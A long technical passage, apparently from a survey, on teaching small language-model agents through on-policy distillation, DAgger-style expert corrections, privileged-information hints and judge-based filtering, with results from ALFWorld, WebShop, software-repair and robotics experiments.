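In on-policy distillation, the learner acts throughout and the expert never writes anything. Instead, the expert computes how probable it finds each token that the learner wrote. The usual objective is to minimise the reverse KL divergence between the learner π and the expert π* in the states that the learner reaches:

KL(π ‖ π*) = E[log π(a|s) − log π*(a|s)],

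where the expectation runs over the learner's own choices of a.

Suppose, at the microwave in the lettuce example, the learner goes to the fridge with probability 0.8 and to the sink with probability 0.2, while the expert's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If the learner chooses the fridge, the weight is ln(0.1/0.8), or −2.08, and that choice becomes less likely. If it chooses the sink, the weight is ln(0.9/0.2), or +1.50. Both weights shrink to zero as the learner's probabilities approach the expert's. In practice, the same calculation applies to every token, including the reasoning before the action, so an attempt of several thousand tokens yields several thousand weights instead of one reward.

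The expert has to output its probabilities because each weight in the formula includes the expert's log-probability for a token that the *learner* chose. A model that returns only text shows what it would have written, but not the probability it assigns to the learner's tokens. The two models normally also have to divide text into the same tokens, so the expert is usually an open-weight model from the learner's own family.

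Cloning minimises the forward KL divergence, which averages over the expert's choices and so pushes the learner to give some probability to everything the expert might do. A small learner may be unable to do this without also giving probability to things the expert would never do. Minimising the reverse KL lets the learner settle on one of the expert's preferred options and ignore the rest, but makes its behaviour less varied.

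Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues described an early version of the method in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). They treat distillation as imitation learning with an expert that can be queried during training, as in DAgger, except that the labels are probabilities over the next token. ImitKD, a 2020 forerunner, had used the learner's own text for part of the training data, and they tried using only the learner's text. They tested single answers, not agents, with learners of 77 million to 800 million parameters and an expert of about 3 billion. Compared with standard distillation on fixed text, the learners improved 2.1 times as much in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. No single measure of divergence between the learner's and the expert's probabilities was best for every task.

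Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) implements the method with a small change to existing reinforcement learning code, which replaces the reward with the weight above and ignores any effect on later tokens. Its learner was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had cloned solutions to 400,000 problems and scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. About 150 steps of distillation raised the score to 70%. By extrapolation, cloning would have needed about 2 million problems to reach the same score. The Qwen team had earlier reached 74.4% on the same test with distillation and 67.6% with reinforcement learning, which took ten times as much computing time.

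In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the learner answers a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, ignoring that they melt. The tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning get the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer gets almost none, because it follows predictably from the text before it. This helps in mathematics because it locates the mistake, but it can be a weakness in long agent tasks, where the expert's probabilities after an early mistake describe how to continue an attempt that may already be lost.

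### When the learner goes wrong early

Agarwal and colleagues note that the method needs a learner that already writes adequate text, and they start with learners that have had supervised training. Weak agents often don't meet this condition. *ATOD* (2026) points out that they tend to make their first mistakes near the start of an attempt. Much of the attempt may therefore already be off course when the expert scores it. This may be why distillation was so far behind DAgger at 3,000 samples in the software experiment, where the expert's turns kept many of DAgger's attempts on course.

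Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, measured the expert's perplexity on the learner's text, which is high when the expert assigns the text low probability. Perplexity rose from turn to turn within an attempt, and it hardly fell between training steps 100 and 200. They conclude that the learner's actions produce histories unfamiliar to the expert, where its guidance becomes unreliable. The measurement doesn't quite prove this, because perplexity would also rise if the expert would still choose the right actions but the learner kept taking different ones.

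Their remedy mixes expert and learner turns, as DAgger does. The expert takes each turn with a probability that falls from 1 to 0 over the first 80% of training, after which the learner acts alone. The learner minimises the reverse KL on its own turns. On the expert's turns it minimises the forward KL, so that it learns actions it would not have chosen. The table shows the average success rate across ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The expert, a 30B Qwen3 model, scores 27.7%.

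| Training | 0.6B learner | 1.7B learner | 4B learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| On-policy distillation | 11.3 | 16.1 | 21.1 |
| The same with fading guidance | 15.0 | 19.9 | 25.4 |

The smallest learner gained the most in relative terms, as expected if weak learners drift furthest. Fading out the expert's help was also necessary. When the expert's share was fixed at 25%, 50% or 75%, the 1.7B learner succeeded in 16.1%, 15.6% and 14.8% of tasks respectively, no better than without guidance. Li, Zheng and colleagues suspect that a learner with constant help gets too little practice at recovering on its own.

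That finding seems to conflict with the software study, where the expert always took at least 60% of the turns and DAgger still beat distillation. The labels may explain the difference. In DAgger, the learner receives the expert's action even on turns the learner controls, so every round trains it to recover from its own mistakes. DAgger might also have done even better if the expert's share of turns had fallen further.

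Other variants leave the learner in control but change how much each turn counts. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) decides at each turn whether to apply the expert's signal and how much weight to give it. *ATOD* observes that a large disagreement late in an attempt is hard to interpret, because both models are then reading a history that may be full of the learner's errors. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) finds that moving closer to the expert does not always help the learner, so it strengthens the signal at turns where the expert's action improves the final outcome of the learner's attempt. This requires a reliable measure of success, which plain distillation does not need.

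*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that copying even a high-scoring expert succeeds only if the learner and the expert reason in compatible ways and the expert has abilities that the learner has not already encountered in training.

*Branching On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different gap, that one attempt shows only one continuation of each decision. The method returns to up to three points in an attempt, chosen for the learner's uncertainty and its disagreement with the expert, and lets the learner continue twice more from each. The expert then scores all the new text. On ALFWorld, a 4B Qwen3 learner improved from 36% to 57%, compared with 49% under ordinary distillation and 52% for the expert itself. A perfect copy would only have matched the expert, so the learner must have gained something beyond imitation.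 One possible reason is that the reverse KL favours the expert's most probable choices over its occasional odd ones.

Both trained learners in that comparison used an extra rule that penalises stray formatting and encourages the model to stop on time. Without it, ordinary distillation reached only 43%. Chen and colleagues found that an expert that doesn't repeat itself in its own attempts can still assign high probability to repetition when given a repetitive history from the learner, in which case distillation reinforces the repetition.

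### Experts that return only text

DAgger and expert corrections work with any model that can write a response, including commercial models available only through an API. But they train the learner to reproduce the expert's wording as well as its decision. *ActionOPD* (Yuan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tries to transfer only the decision.

In each state, the learner writes four responses and the expert writes three. A learner response gets a reward if its action means the same as one of the expert's. A program compares tool names and arguments, and a language model judges the remaining cases, such as two differently worded messages telling a customer that a ticket can't be changed. If two of the expert's responses take action A and one takes action B, a learner response with A gets 1.25 and one with B gets 1. A valid response that matches none of the expert's actions gets 0, and an invalid one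 gets −1. The learner carries out one of its highest-scoring responses and then trains on all four by reinforcement learning.

This does not need probabilities or shared tokens, but it brings back a limit of filtered imitation. If all four responses are valid and none matches the expert's action, they receive equal rewards and the method skips that state, so the learner does not learn the right action even though the expert has provided it.

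Yuan and colleagues trained on 6,697 simulated tool-use tasks and tested on four other benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the expert, the average score of a 4B Qwen3 learner rose from 30.8 to 37.7, and that of an 8B learner from 35.6 to 40.0. The expert averages 71.2, so the learners closed 17% and 12% of the gap. On simulated customer service, the method beat token-level distillation by 0.4 points on single attempts. Cloning did worse on single attempts but most often solved the same task in all four attempts, so none of the three methods is clearly ahead.

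*CoT-Proxy* (2026) reaches a similar goal by cloning. It trains a reasoning model on the expert's actions with the reasoning left blank, and penalises it for moving away from the original model. When used, the learner still reasons in its own way, but its overall behaviour follows the expert's. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) is also designed for learning from text-only experts on long tasks, and has the two models communicate.

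### Learners that are not language models

A language model can also teach a small network that controls a robot, but the language model is too slow to answer 20 times a second. In *LLM-based Interactive Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), Werner, Chu and colleagues avoid this by having the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 write its policy as a Python program before training starts. One prompt has the model break the task into steps, and further prompts have it write the code that calculates each movement and checks whether a step is complete. The program then acts as the expert, using almost no compute per query.

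LLM-iTeach compares the program's movement with the learner's at every moment. If the directions differ by less than 20 degrees, the system acts as a judge and approves the learner's movement, and the learner trains on that. Otherwise the system acts as an expert, so the robot carries out the program's movement and the learner trains on the correction. Corrections get a larger weight when they are rare.

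The results are averages over four simulated tasks, such as pressing a button and closing a microwave.

| Method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| The program controls the robot itself | 89 |
| Cloning, 400 demonstrations by the program | 88 |
| LLM-iTeach, 400 episodes | 93 |
| A human teacher, 100 episodes | 91 |

The learner did slightly better than its expert, the program. It only equalled the program when it learned from corrections alone, so Werner and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety added by the learner's own approved movements. The human teacher was more efficient, since LLM-iTeach reached only 85% after 100 episodes, the same as cloning. LLM-iTeach was weakest at closing the microwave, where the program reaches for the handle although a push anywhere on the door would work.

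The learner fell much further behind the program on longer tasks. When the robot had to stack one block, the program succeeded in 82% of attempts and the learner in 77%. With two blocks the figures were 62% and 25%, and with three they were 36% and 10%. Cloning succeeded in only 6% of attempts with three blocks. The learner may have struggled partly because it relies on a camera on the robot's arm, while the program reads the exact position of every object from the simulator.

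## What if the expert makes mistakes or knows things the learner cannot see?

DAgger assumes that the expert's answers are right and that the learner could choose the same actions from what it has observed. Both assumptions held fairly well for the human driver in the kart game, who saw the same screen as the learner. A language model often violates the first assumption. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solves only 66% of ALFWorld tasks in new rooms by itself, and correcting a learner can be harder than doing the task. *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) gives the example of a learner that has to heat a mug but has put the wrong object in the microwave. The expert has to take that object out first. DAgger also asks for the right action at every step, but *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026)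 points out that a search query or a piece of code may turn out to be a mistake only several steps later.

One way to reduce the expert's mistakes is to give it *privileged information*, meaning facts that the learner will not have once deployed, such as the location of every object or the correct answer. But the expert may then choose actions based on facts the learner cannot see, which violates the second assumption.

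### Directions the learner cannot follow

Suppose a robot in the middle of a long corridor has to fetch a mug that is equally likely to be at either end. The expert knows where the mug is and walks straight to it. The learner cannot see that far, so both cases look the same to it. Half of its training labels are "left" and half are "right", so the policy that fits them best goes each way with probability 0.5 at every step. A random walk like this takes d² steps on average to move d steps from its start. If an end comes into view 10 steps from the middle, the learner needs 100 steps on average to get that far, but would need only 10 if it kept walking in one direction.

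Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, analyse a corridor like this one and prove the general rule. A learner that fits the expert's labels exactly ends up with

π(a|o) = E[π*(a|s) | o],

where s is the full state and o is the part the learner observes. In other words, it averages the expert's behaviour over all the situations that it can't tell apart. More demonstrations do not help.

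Imitating the average of the expert's actions can also do worse than make the learner wander. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent faces four doors. One gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a fixed code, which the agent must discover by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and only the expert knows which is which. A learner that copies this expert picks among the three at random and gets −0.67 on average. It never learns the code, because the expert never needs it. Weihs and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the expert's action from the learner's observations. The learner imitates the expert where this prediction is good and learns from rewards elsewhere.

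Meher, He and colleagues (2026), in *Racing the Clock*, measured the effect in simulated homes, where a robot has to find as many objects of one kind as it can within a step limit. They compared two planning programs as experts, one that had the location of every object and one that had to search. The second program searched using what it could see through doorways and which rooms usually contain such objects. The fully informed program found more objects itself, but its learner did worse. With 2,000 steps in ten unfamiliar homes, that learner found 65.5% of the reachable objects, while the learner that copied the searching program found 72.7%. Even a learner that copied a simple program, which just headed for unexplored space, found 68.5%.

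### Hints that do not give the answer away

Choudhury and Sodhi's method, LEAP, is meant to keep the benefit of privileged information without this drawback. The learner first clones demonstrations and then attempts the training tasks. GPT-4o receives each failed attempt together with the hidden information. In ALFWorld, this information is the objects needed, their locations and an efficient sequence of actions. In the online shop WebShop, it includes an example of a suitable product, and in InterCode, a set of Linux command-line tasks, it is the correct command. GPT-4o then writes better reasons and actions for the steps of the attempt, taking the learner's earlier actions as given. The learner trains on these corrections and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats.

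The prompt forbids GPT-4o to reveal the hidden information. Each reason it gives has to follow from what the learner had seen, and should state a general principle. In one attempt, the learner searches drawer after drawer for a phone that is on a desk. GPT-4o's correction is to go to the desk, with the reason that phones are often on desks. When looking for a watch, an earlier version of the learner searched the shelves one by one. After training on such corrections, the learner looks on the side table and the dresser instead. Choudhury and Sodhi attribute most of the learner's advantage over GPT-4o to this better sense of where objects tend to be in ALFWorld.

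Their guarantee shows what the method has to balance. With J now standing for total reward instead of cost,

J(π)/T ≥ J(π*)/T − H(ε + γ).

H is the most reward the learner can lose by departing once from the expert's action, much like u in DAgger's guarantee, and γ is a training error that shrinks over the rounds. The new term is ε, the average distance between the expert's action probabilities and those of the best policy that sees only the history. Information hidden from the learner raises the expert's reward J(π*), but it can also raise ε. In the corridor, while neither end is in view, ε is 1 on a scale from 0 to 2 however the learner divides its probability between left and right, so training cannot reduce it.

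The ideal compromise is an expert that acts as much like the fully informed one as possible while staying within a set distance of what the same model would do without the hidden information. One approximation is to generate several corrections and prefer those that are probable both with and without that information. The table illustrates this for the phone, with invented probabilities and equal weight on both conditions.

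| Correction | Probability with the location | Probability without it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the desk, because the phone is there | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Go to the desk, because phones are often on desks | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Open drawer 4, because phones fit in drawers | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.003 |

The correction in the middle row has by far the best score. Choudhury and Sodhi could not compute such scores because GPT-4o does not expose the necessary probabilities, so they rely on the prompt to have a similar effect.

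They tested the balance in ALFWorld with five prompts, each encouraging GPT-4o to use more of the hidden information than the last. The learner solved 66% of tasks before any corrections. After one round, it solved 73% with the most cautious prompt, 91% with the middle one and 5% with the most permissive. In their examples, the middle and most permissive prompts both produced the right action, but the most permissive one also put the object's location into the reason. A learner trained on such reasons presumably starts to assert locations it cannot know.

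### Can the learner surpass its expert?

The table compares GPT-4o acting on its own with learners before and after LEAP. The learners in ALFWorld and WebShop are Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters.

| | Cloned learner | Best learner after corrections | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, new rooms (% solved) | 65.7 | 91.8 | 65.7 |
| WebShop (score) | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| InterCode, 8B learner (% solved) | 41.4 | 49.9 | 71.3 |
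| InterCode, 70B learner (% solved) | 60.3 | 71.8 | 71.3 |

The learner beat GPT-4o clearly in ALFWorld and narrowly in WebShop. In InterCode, the large learner only matched GPT-4o and the small one stayed far behind. GPT-4o had hidden information when it wrote the corrections but not in these tests, so a learner that beat it here would not necessarily beat the better-informed expert that taught it.

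The results also depended on how the learner used the corrections. Supervised training on them brought it to 91.0% in ALFWorld after one round. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the learner to prefer each correction to its own original step, reached only about 71%.

The expert did not have to be GPT-4o. In another ALFWorld experiment, the 8B learner corrected its own failed attempts, seeing the hidden information only while it wrote the corrections. Its success rate rose from 65.7% to 82.1% and then 91.8% in two rounds, the same as with GPT-4o. Choudhury and Sodhi conclude that most of the improvement in ALFWorld comes from the hidden information. But the learner had first cloned demonstrations that included reasons written by GPT-4o, and before any training it solved under 1% of tasks.

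Later work has turned this idea into a form of on-policy distillation. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) describes the basic version, called on-policy self-distillation. A model answers a problem, then learns to match the token probabilities that the same model produces with a verified solution in its prompt. This removes the need for a larger expert from the same family. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) also trains the model in its role as expert to earn high rewards while staying close to the learner, a compromise similar to LEAP's.

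Self-distillation has the same weakness as the expert in the corridor. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that hints about a specific problem may not transfer to a learner without them, and that training on them can make reasoning models check and correct their own work less. This is plausible, because an expert that already has the solution has little need to check its work. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, concludes that hints become riskier the more they presuppose the solution.

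### Correcting one mistake and checking the result

Lyu and colleagues deal with an unreliable expert by using few of its actions and testing each one. Their method, SCoRe, starts with a learner trained to imitate a small set of demonstrations.

1. The learner attempts a task from start to finish.
2. The expert reads the whole attempt, compares the final answer with the correct one and finds the earliest mistake.
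3. The expert replaces that one step, and the learner continues from there.
4. If the learner fails again, the expert corrects the next mistake, up to five times.
5. If the final answer is right, the corrected attempt goes into the training data for imitation. If not, it stays out.

Most tasks needed only one correction. The final step filters out the expert's errors, since a wrong correction will usually lead to a wrong answer. The test is indirect, so it also discards good corrections when the learner makes a later mistake, and keeps poor ones when the learner succeeds anyway. Lyu and colleagues did not run an ablation without the filter, so its benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

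The filter also does not catch leaked answers. It checks the final answer, so it can reject false corrections but still reward those that depend on privileged information. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which award the performer of "Smoke on the Water" earned. The learner finds several awards for Deep Purple and its singer and answers with an Ivor Novello Award, but the answer key has the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame. The expert's replacement step names the Hall of Fame and searches for the band's induction. The learner had not found that honour, so the expert probably took it from the answer key. The attempt then passes the filter because it ends with the expected answer.

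In the main experiment, the learner was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the expert was the 72-billion-parameter version. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks covering mathematics and multi-step factual questions.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cloning full demonstrations | 43.0 |
| Imitating corrected attempts | 46.1 |
| Cloning, then GRPO | 48.2 |
| Imitating corrected attempts, then reinforcement learning from just before the mistake | 52.3 |
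| The expert itself | 51.1 |

Imitating corrected attempts beat cloning by 3 points with the same number of training tasks. Reinforcement learning then added twice as many points, which took the learner past the expert. During reinforcement learning, the learner restarts just before its original mistake. It earns the full reward for a correct final answer, a partial reward for reproducing the expert's correction, and a small one for avoiding the mistake. The score fell to 48.4 when the learner had to start each task from the beginning instead. Doubling the number of corrected attempts for imitation, from 5,000 to 10,000, did not clearly improve the score. The corrections were apparently more useful for showing the learner where to practise than as actions to copy.

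### Rewriting failures in the learner's own style

For imitation, SCoRe can use only attempts that the learner finishes, though for reinforcement learning it keeps some of the tasks that remain unsolved after several corrections. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), the expert instead rewrites the rest of a failed attempt. The agents operate a web browser in TimeWarp, a benchmark that recreates websites in the designs of different eras. The expert is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the main learner is a Qwen 3.5 model with 4 billion parameters that has already cloned the expert's successful demonstrations.

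The expert finds the first wrong step and rewrites the learner's full response at that step and every later one, including its reasoning, plan, notes and action. The rewritten actions never run in the browser, so each one responds to a page that the learner reached. The expert sees no information that is hidden from the learner.

The expert can still misjudge where an attempt went wrong. If it picks a step that is too early, the only harm is some unnecessary rewriting, but if it picks one that is too late, the mistake stays in the training data as an example to copy. Two people checked 200 failed attempts. The expert was never late when they defined the mistake as the point after which the agent could no longer finish within the step limit, but it was late in about 10% of cases when they defined it as the start of a loop that the agent never escaped.

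Rewriting in the learner's style also addresses the problem that ordinary training mostly teaches the expert's phrasing. This happens because a small model assigns low probability to a large model's text, much more so for the reasoning than for the action. Ishmam and Marino show the expert three samples of the learner's writing and ask it to copy the style but not the decisions. In training, they give more weight to sentences that make the correct action more probable and penalise the learner for moving its reasoning far from its original wording.

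The training data came from only 15 failed attempts with 432 recorded steps. The expert rewrote 403 of these steps and left the other 29, which came before the mistakes, unchanged. A *grounding filter* then removed 40 rewrites, about one in ten, because they referred to things the learner had not observed. This left 392 steps. The expert had no privileged information, so it had presumably filled in plausible details.

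The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved on the version of the websites used in training.

| Training | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Cloning full demonstrations | 29.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (a version of GRPO) | 30.4 |
| The learner rewrites its own failures | 23.6 |
| The expert takes over and finishes the task | 25.6 |
| The expert rewrites in its own style | 33.0 |
| The expert rewrites in the learner's style | 41.1 |
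| GPT-5.5 itself | 70.9 |

The rewrites improved on cloning by 11 points, and most of that gain depended on the style. On five versions of the websites that were new to the learner, it solved 35% to 39% of tasks with the rewrites and 26% to 29% with cloning. A 9B learner stayed near 25% with cloning, however many times it went through the demonstrations, but reached about 35% with the rewrites.

The learner got worse when it rewrote its own failures, whereas self-correction worked very well in ALFWorld. The tasks differ, but the ALFWorld learner could also see the locations and the solution while it made corrections. Without such help, a model that has just failed often can't tell which of its decisions was wrong.

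The expert's mistakes seem to cause few of the learner's remaining failures. When GPT-5.5 took over at the step it had identified, it completed 14 of the 15 failed tasks. But the choice of expert mattered a great deal. The learner solved 33.3% of tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the editor and 26.9% with the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B, which is less than it solved after cloning alone.

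## Is it better to have the model judge actions or choose them?

The answer depends mainly on whether the model acts better than the learner. Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-4 in both roles, with a limit of 100,000 output tokens in each. As a judge, GPT-4 supplied the verdicts for the small feedback model. As an expert, it named the next action after the cloned policy had played for some steps, and the learner trained on these answers together with the original demonstrations. In another condition, which Zhong and colleagues call DAgger, GPT-4 went through recorded attempts and named actions for many steps at once. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed.

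| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 acting by itself | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Learner cloned from demonstrations | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Plus GPT-4's actions, one at a time | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| Plus GPT-4's actions, in batches (DAgger) | 55.2 | 22.5 | 50.2 |
| Plus the learner's own approved actions | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |

Judging worked best in all three environments, but it improved on cloning by only one or two points. In ALFWorld, the learner that used judgments finished 8.1 points ahead of the one that copied GPT-4's actions one at a time, mostly because copying left the learner 6.6 points worse than it had been after cloning. The split was almost the same in ScienceWorld. In Touchdown, copying made no clear difference.

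### Why copying GPT-4 did harm

Zhong and colleagues attribute the result to the number of available actions. An expert has to find a good action among all the available ones, while a judge only has to assess the one the learner took. If they are right, copying should do the most harm in ScienceWorld, which has roughly 1,900 actions per state.

The results support this only in part. When GPT-4 named actions one at a time, the learner lost 6.8 points in ScienceWorld and 6.6 in ALFWorld by copying them, although ScienceWorld has about 60 times as many actions to choose from. The batched condition fits the explanation better, since the learner lost 23.3 points in ScienceWorld and about 7 in each of the other environments. But GPT-4 completed just 3.2% of tasks in Touchdown, where it usually had two options. Something else must have made that environment hard, perhaps the patchy text descriptions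 of the street scenes.

The number of labels does not explain the gap either. Verdicts are shorter than actions, so GPT-4 could give more of them within the token limit. But in the batched condition, GPT-4 labelled exactly as many examples with actions as it did when judging, and the learner did worse in every environment than when GPT-4 chose actions one at a time. The extra labels may have given the learner more mistakes to copy, although choosing actions in batches may also have been harder.

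A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 was a much worse player than the learner. For a rough estimate, suppose that one wrong action ruins an attempt and that errors are independent. GPT-4's 3.0% success rate on ALFWorld tasks, which take about 20 steps, would then mean it was right at 84% of steps, while the cloned learner's 62.6% would mean it was right at 98%. On this estimate, GPT-4 makes about seven times as many errors per step as the learner. The true accuracies are probably lower, because agents can recover from many mistakes.

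Some of those errors probably came from the prompt, which has GPT-4 choose an action without reasoning first. A limit on output tokens also discourages reasoning, since tokens used for reasoning leave fewer for labels. The table therefore compares judging with a weak form of acting. In Choudhury and Sodhi's experiments, GPT-4o, a later model in a different setup, solved 66% of ALFWorld tasks.

Having the model judge actions does not always work better than having it choose them, though. When Zhong and colleagues used Llama 2, a weaker open-weight model, as the judge, the learner completed 56.0% of ALFWorld tasks, the same as when it copied GPT-4's actions.

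### What an output limit leaves out

The same amount of output can cost different amounts, because providers also charge for input. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) calculates the price of an expert from its new input, cached input and output, and includes attempts that the filter later discards. Providers typically charge four to five times as much for an output token as for a new input token, and about a tenth of the new input price for cached input.

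In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, most of the tokens the model processed were probably input. Twenty steps of history in ScienceWorld come to about 5,000 tokens. An expert reads them to write one action of about six tokens, while a judge reads a similar amount and writes about a dozen tokens to judge 20 actions. At these averages, 100,000 tokens of output require some 80 million tokens of input for the expert and 40 million for the judge, so if anything, the limit on output allowed more total tokens for copying the expert.

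The limit also leaves out other work that judging requires. Someone has to train the feedback model, which took up to a day on one graphics processor, and the learner has to make new attempts for it to judge.

### When the learner's own successes do not help

Lauffer and colleagues found the opposite in software repair. Besides testing expert corrections, they trained learners on their own successful attempts. The 32B learner went through the training tasks three times, and 36% of its attempts passed the unit tests. Training on those that passed made it much worse. The 7B learner gained little or nothing from training on its own successful attempts. Both learners improved when they were trained to copy a stronger expert.

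One difference from the earlier study is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert for the 32B learner, was clearly better at the task than the learner. The earlier study's expert, GPT-4, was far worse than the policy it was meant to improve.

The filter also differs. Unit tests check only the final patch, so attempts full of aimless reading can pass. Lauffer and colleagues therefore removed attempts with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. Such attempts made up only 8% of the data, but leaving them among the expert corrections reduced the share of issues the 7B learner solved from 17% to 11%, which was lower than before the training.

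Lauffer and colleagues did not try a judge that looked at single steps, which might have rejected the pointless reading and kept the repair. They did apply the repetition filter to the learners' own successes, so obvious loops cannot be the whole reason the 32B learner got worse.

The learner's history may matter too. This learner had already cloned Claude, so its own attempts were imperfect imitations of data it had seen. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without such preparation. That model solved only about 11% of issues in SWE-bench Verified, mainly because it wrote badly formatted commands. It solved about 20% after training on 6,548 of its own attempts that passed the tests, excluding every turn that had caused a formatting error.

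Self-imitation is ideal for formatting because the model already formats correctly some of the time, and a program can detect the errors with near certainty. Neither is true of finding the right file in an unfamiliar codebase.

*CyberForge* (2026) compares the two sources of data more directly. It plants security vulnerabilities in code repositories and trains agents on accepted attempts at the resulting tasks. Learners of every size improved when they trained on their own attempts, but those that trained on attempts by a stronger expert, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 2.4 to 6.7 points higher on the PatchEval benchmark. On SEC-bench, training on the expert's attempts raised Gemma 4 31B from 58.0% to 72.7%, within 1.3 points of the expert.

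The pattern also appears in training on single answers, where errors can't compound over later steps. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examines a common recipe in which a learner first clones answers from a weaker model such as GPT-3.5, then does reinforcement learning with GPT-4 as the judge. Cloning GPT-4's answers, with no judge, gave better results than existing versions of this recipe. Sharma and colleagues attribute virtually all of the gain from the judging stage to the judge being a stronger model than the demonstrator. A fair comparison has to use the same model in both roles, which many pipelines don't do.

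Copying a competent expert can make a learner worse even when the expert's actions are right, because the format of the expert's output can also cause problems. In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), learners that cloned successful attempts by OpenAI's o3-mini got worse at software repair, while those that cloned Claude or a large Qwen model improved. Because o3-mini often put its reasoning in one turn and its tool call in the next, its imitators learned to write turns of pure reasoning and stopped calling tools. Joining each pair of turns into one fixed the problem. Format is unlikely to explain the result in Zhong and colleagues' case, though, because their policy picks its action from a list of available ones.

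### A worked example

A small calculation over 100 states, each with one right action, shows how these results fit together. The learner takes the right action in 70 states, and the expert would do so in 60. The judge approves 80% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones, and all errors are independent.

If the learner copies the expert everywhere, it corrects its answer in 18 of the 30 states where it was wrong, but switches to a wrong answer in 28 of the 70 where it was right. The expert's labels are 60% correct, so a learner that fits them exactly drops from 70% accuracy to 60%.

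With filtering, the judge keeps 56 right actions and 6 wrong ones. So 90% of the labels are correct, but they cover only 62 of the 100 states. The other 38 include 24 of the 30 states where the learner was wrong. Filtering provides no correct action for those 24, so the learner can improve in them only by generalising from similar states.

The two roles can also be combined. The learner keeps the actions the judge approved, and the expert supplies an action in the 38 states where the judge rejected the learner's action. The expert is right in about 23 of these, so all 100 states have a label and 79 of the labels are correct.

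Now let the expert's accuracy vary while everything else stays the same. The table gives the share of correct labels.

| Expert's accuracy | Copy the expert everywhere | Keep only approved actions | Keep approved actions, ask the expert for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90%, in 62 states | 60% |
| 30% | 30% | 90%, in 62 states | 67% |
| 60% | 60% | 90%, in 62 states | 79% |
| 90% | 90% | 90%, in 62 states | 90% |
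| 95% | 95% | 90%, in 62 states | 92% |

If the expert's accuracy is e, the combination produces 0.56 + 0.38e correct labels per state, and copying produces e. The combination is better as long as e is below 0.56/0.62, or 90%, which is the share of approved actions that are right. Above that threshold, the expert is more reliable than the judge's approvals, so consulting the judge lowers accuracy by letting some of the learner's mistakes through.

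There is also a lower threshold of 37%, because 14 of the 38 rejected actions were right. An expert with lower accuracy than this makes the rejected states worse on average, so it is better to leave those states out. This is why the first two rows of the last column are below the 70% that the learner reaches alone.

Zhong and colleagues' experiment resembles the upper rows, where the expert is much weaker than the learner. The software experiments are closer to the bottom rows. The percentages don't carry over to these experiments, because an agent that is right in only 70% of states would rarely finish a long task.

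Independence is the weakest assumption, because the states in which the learner fails are often hard for the expert too. If the expert is right in 60% of all states but only 40% of those where the judge rejects the learner's action, the combination yields 71% correct labels, barely more than the learner's 70%. If the same model is both judge and expert, it may also approve the mistakes it would have made itself.

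The ranking can also change during training, because the learner improves and the expert does not. In a ScienceWorld example from *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a learner that began at 20.8% was distilled from an expert that scores 26.4%. The learner passed the expert but then stayed at 31% to 34%, while a learner trained by reinforcement learning with a world model reached 52.9%. The expert's weakness may not be the only cause of the plateau, because the expert also assigned very low probability to the learner's reasoning, and the learner's typical response shrank from 77 tokens to 12.

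Some existing methods, such as LLM-iTeach for robots, already combine the roles in this way. Slinko and colleagues reverse the arrangement, with a strong agent acting and a judge masking its harmful steps. In a sample of 444 human-labelled steps, the judge found only 28% of the harmful ones, but the masking still helped. Most steps in a failed attempt are harmless, so even a weak filter can leave useful training data.

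### Why a poor actor can be a good judge

The example gives the judge and the expert separate error rates, but the same model may play both roles. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model can be bad at choosing actions and still be useful as a judge. Most of its experiments use JEV, a commercial model that answers a question with a choice or a score instead of text.

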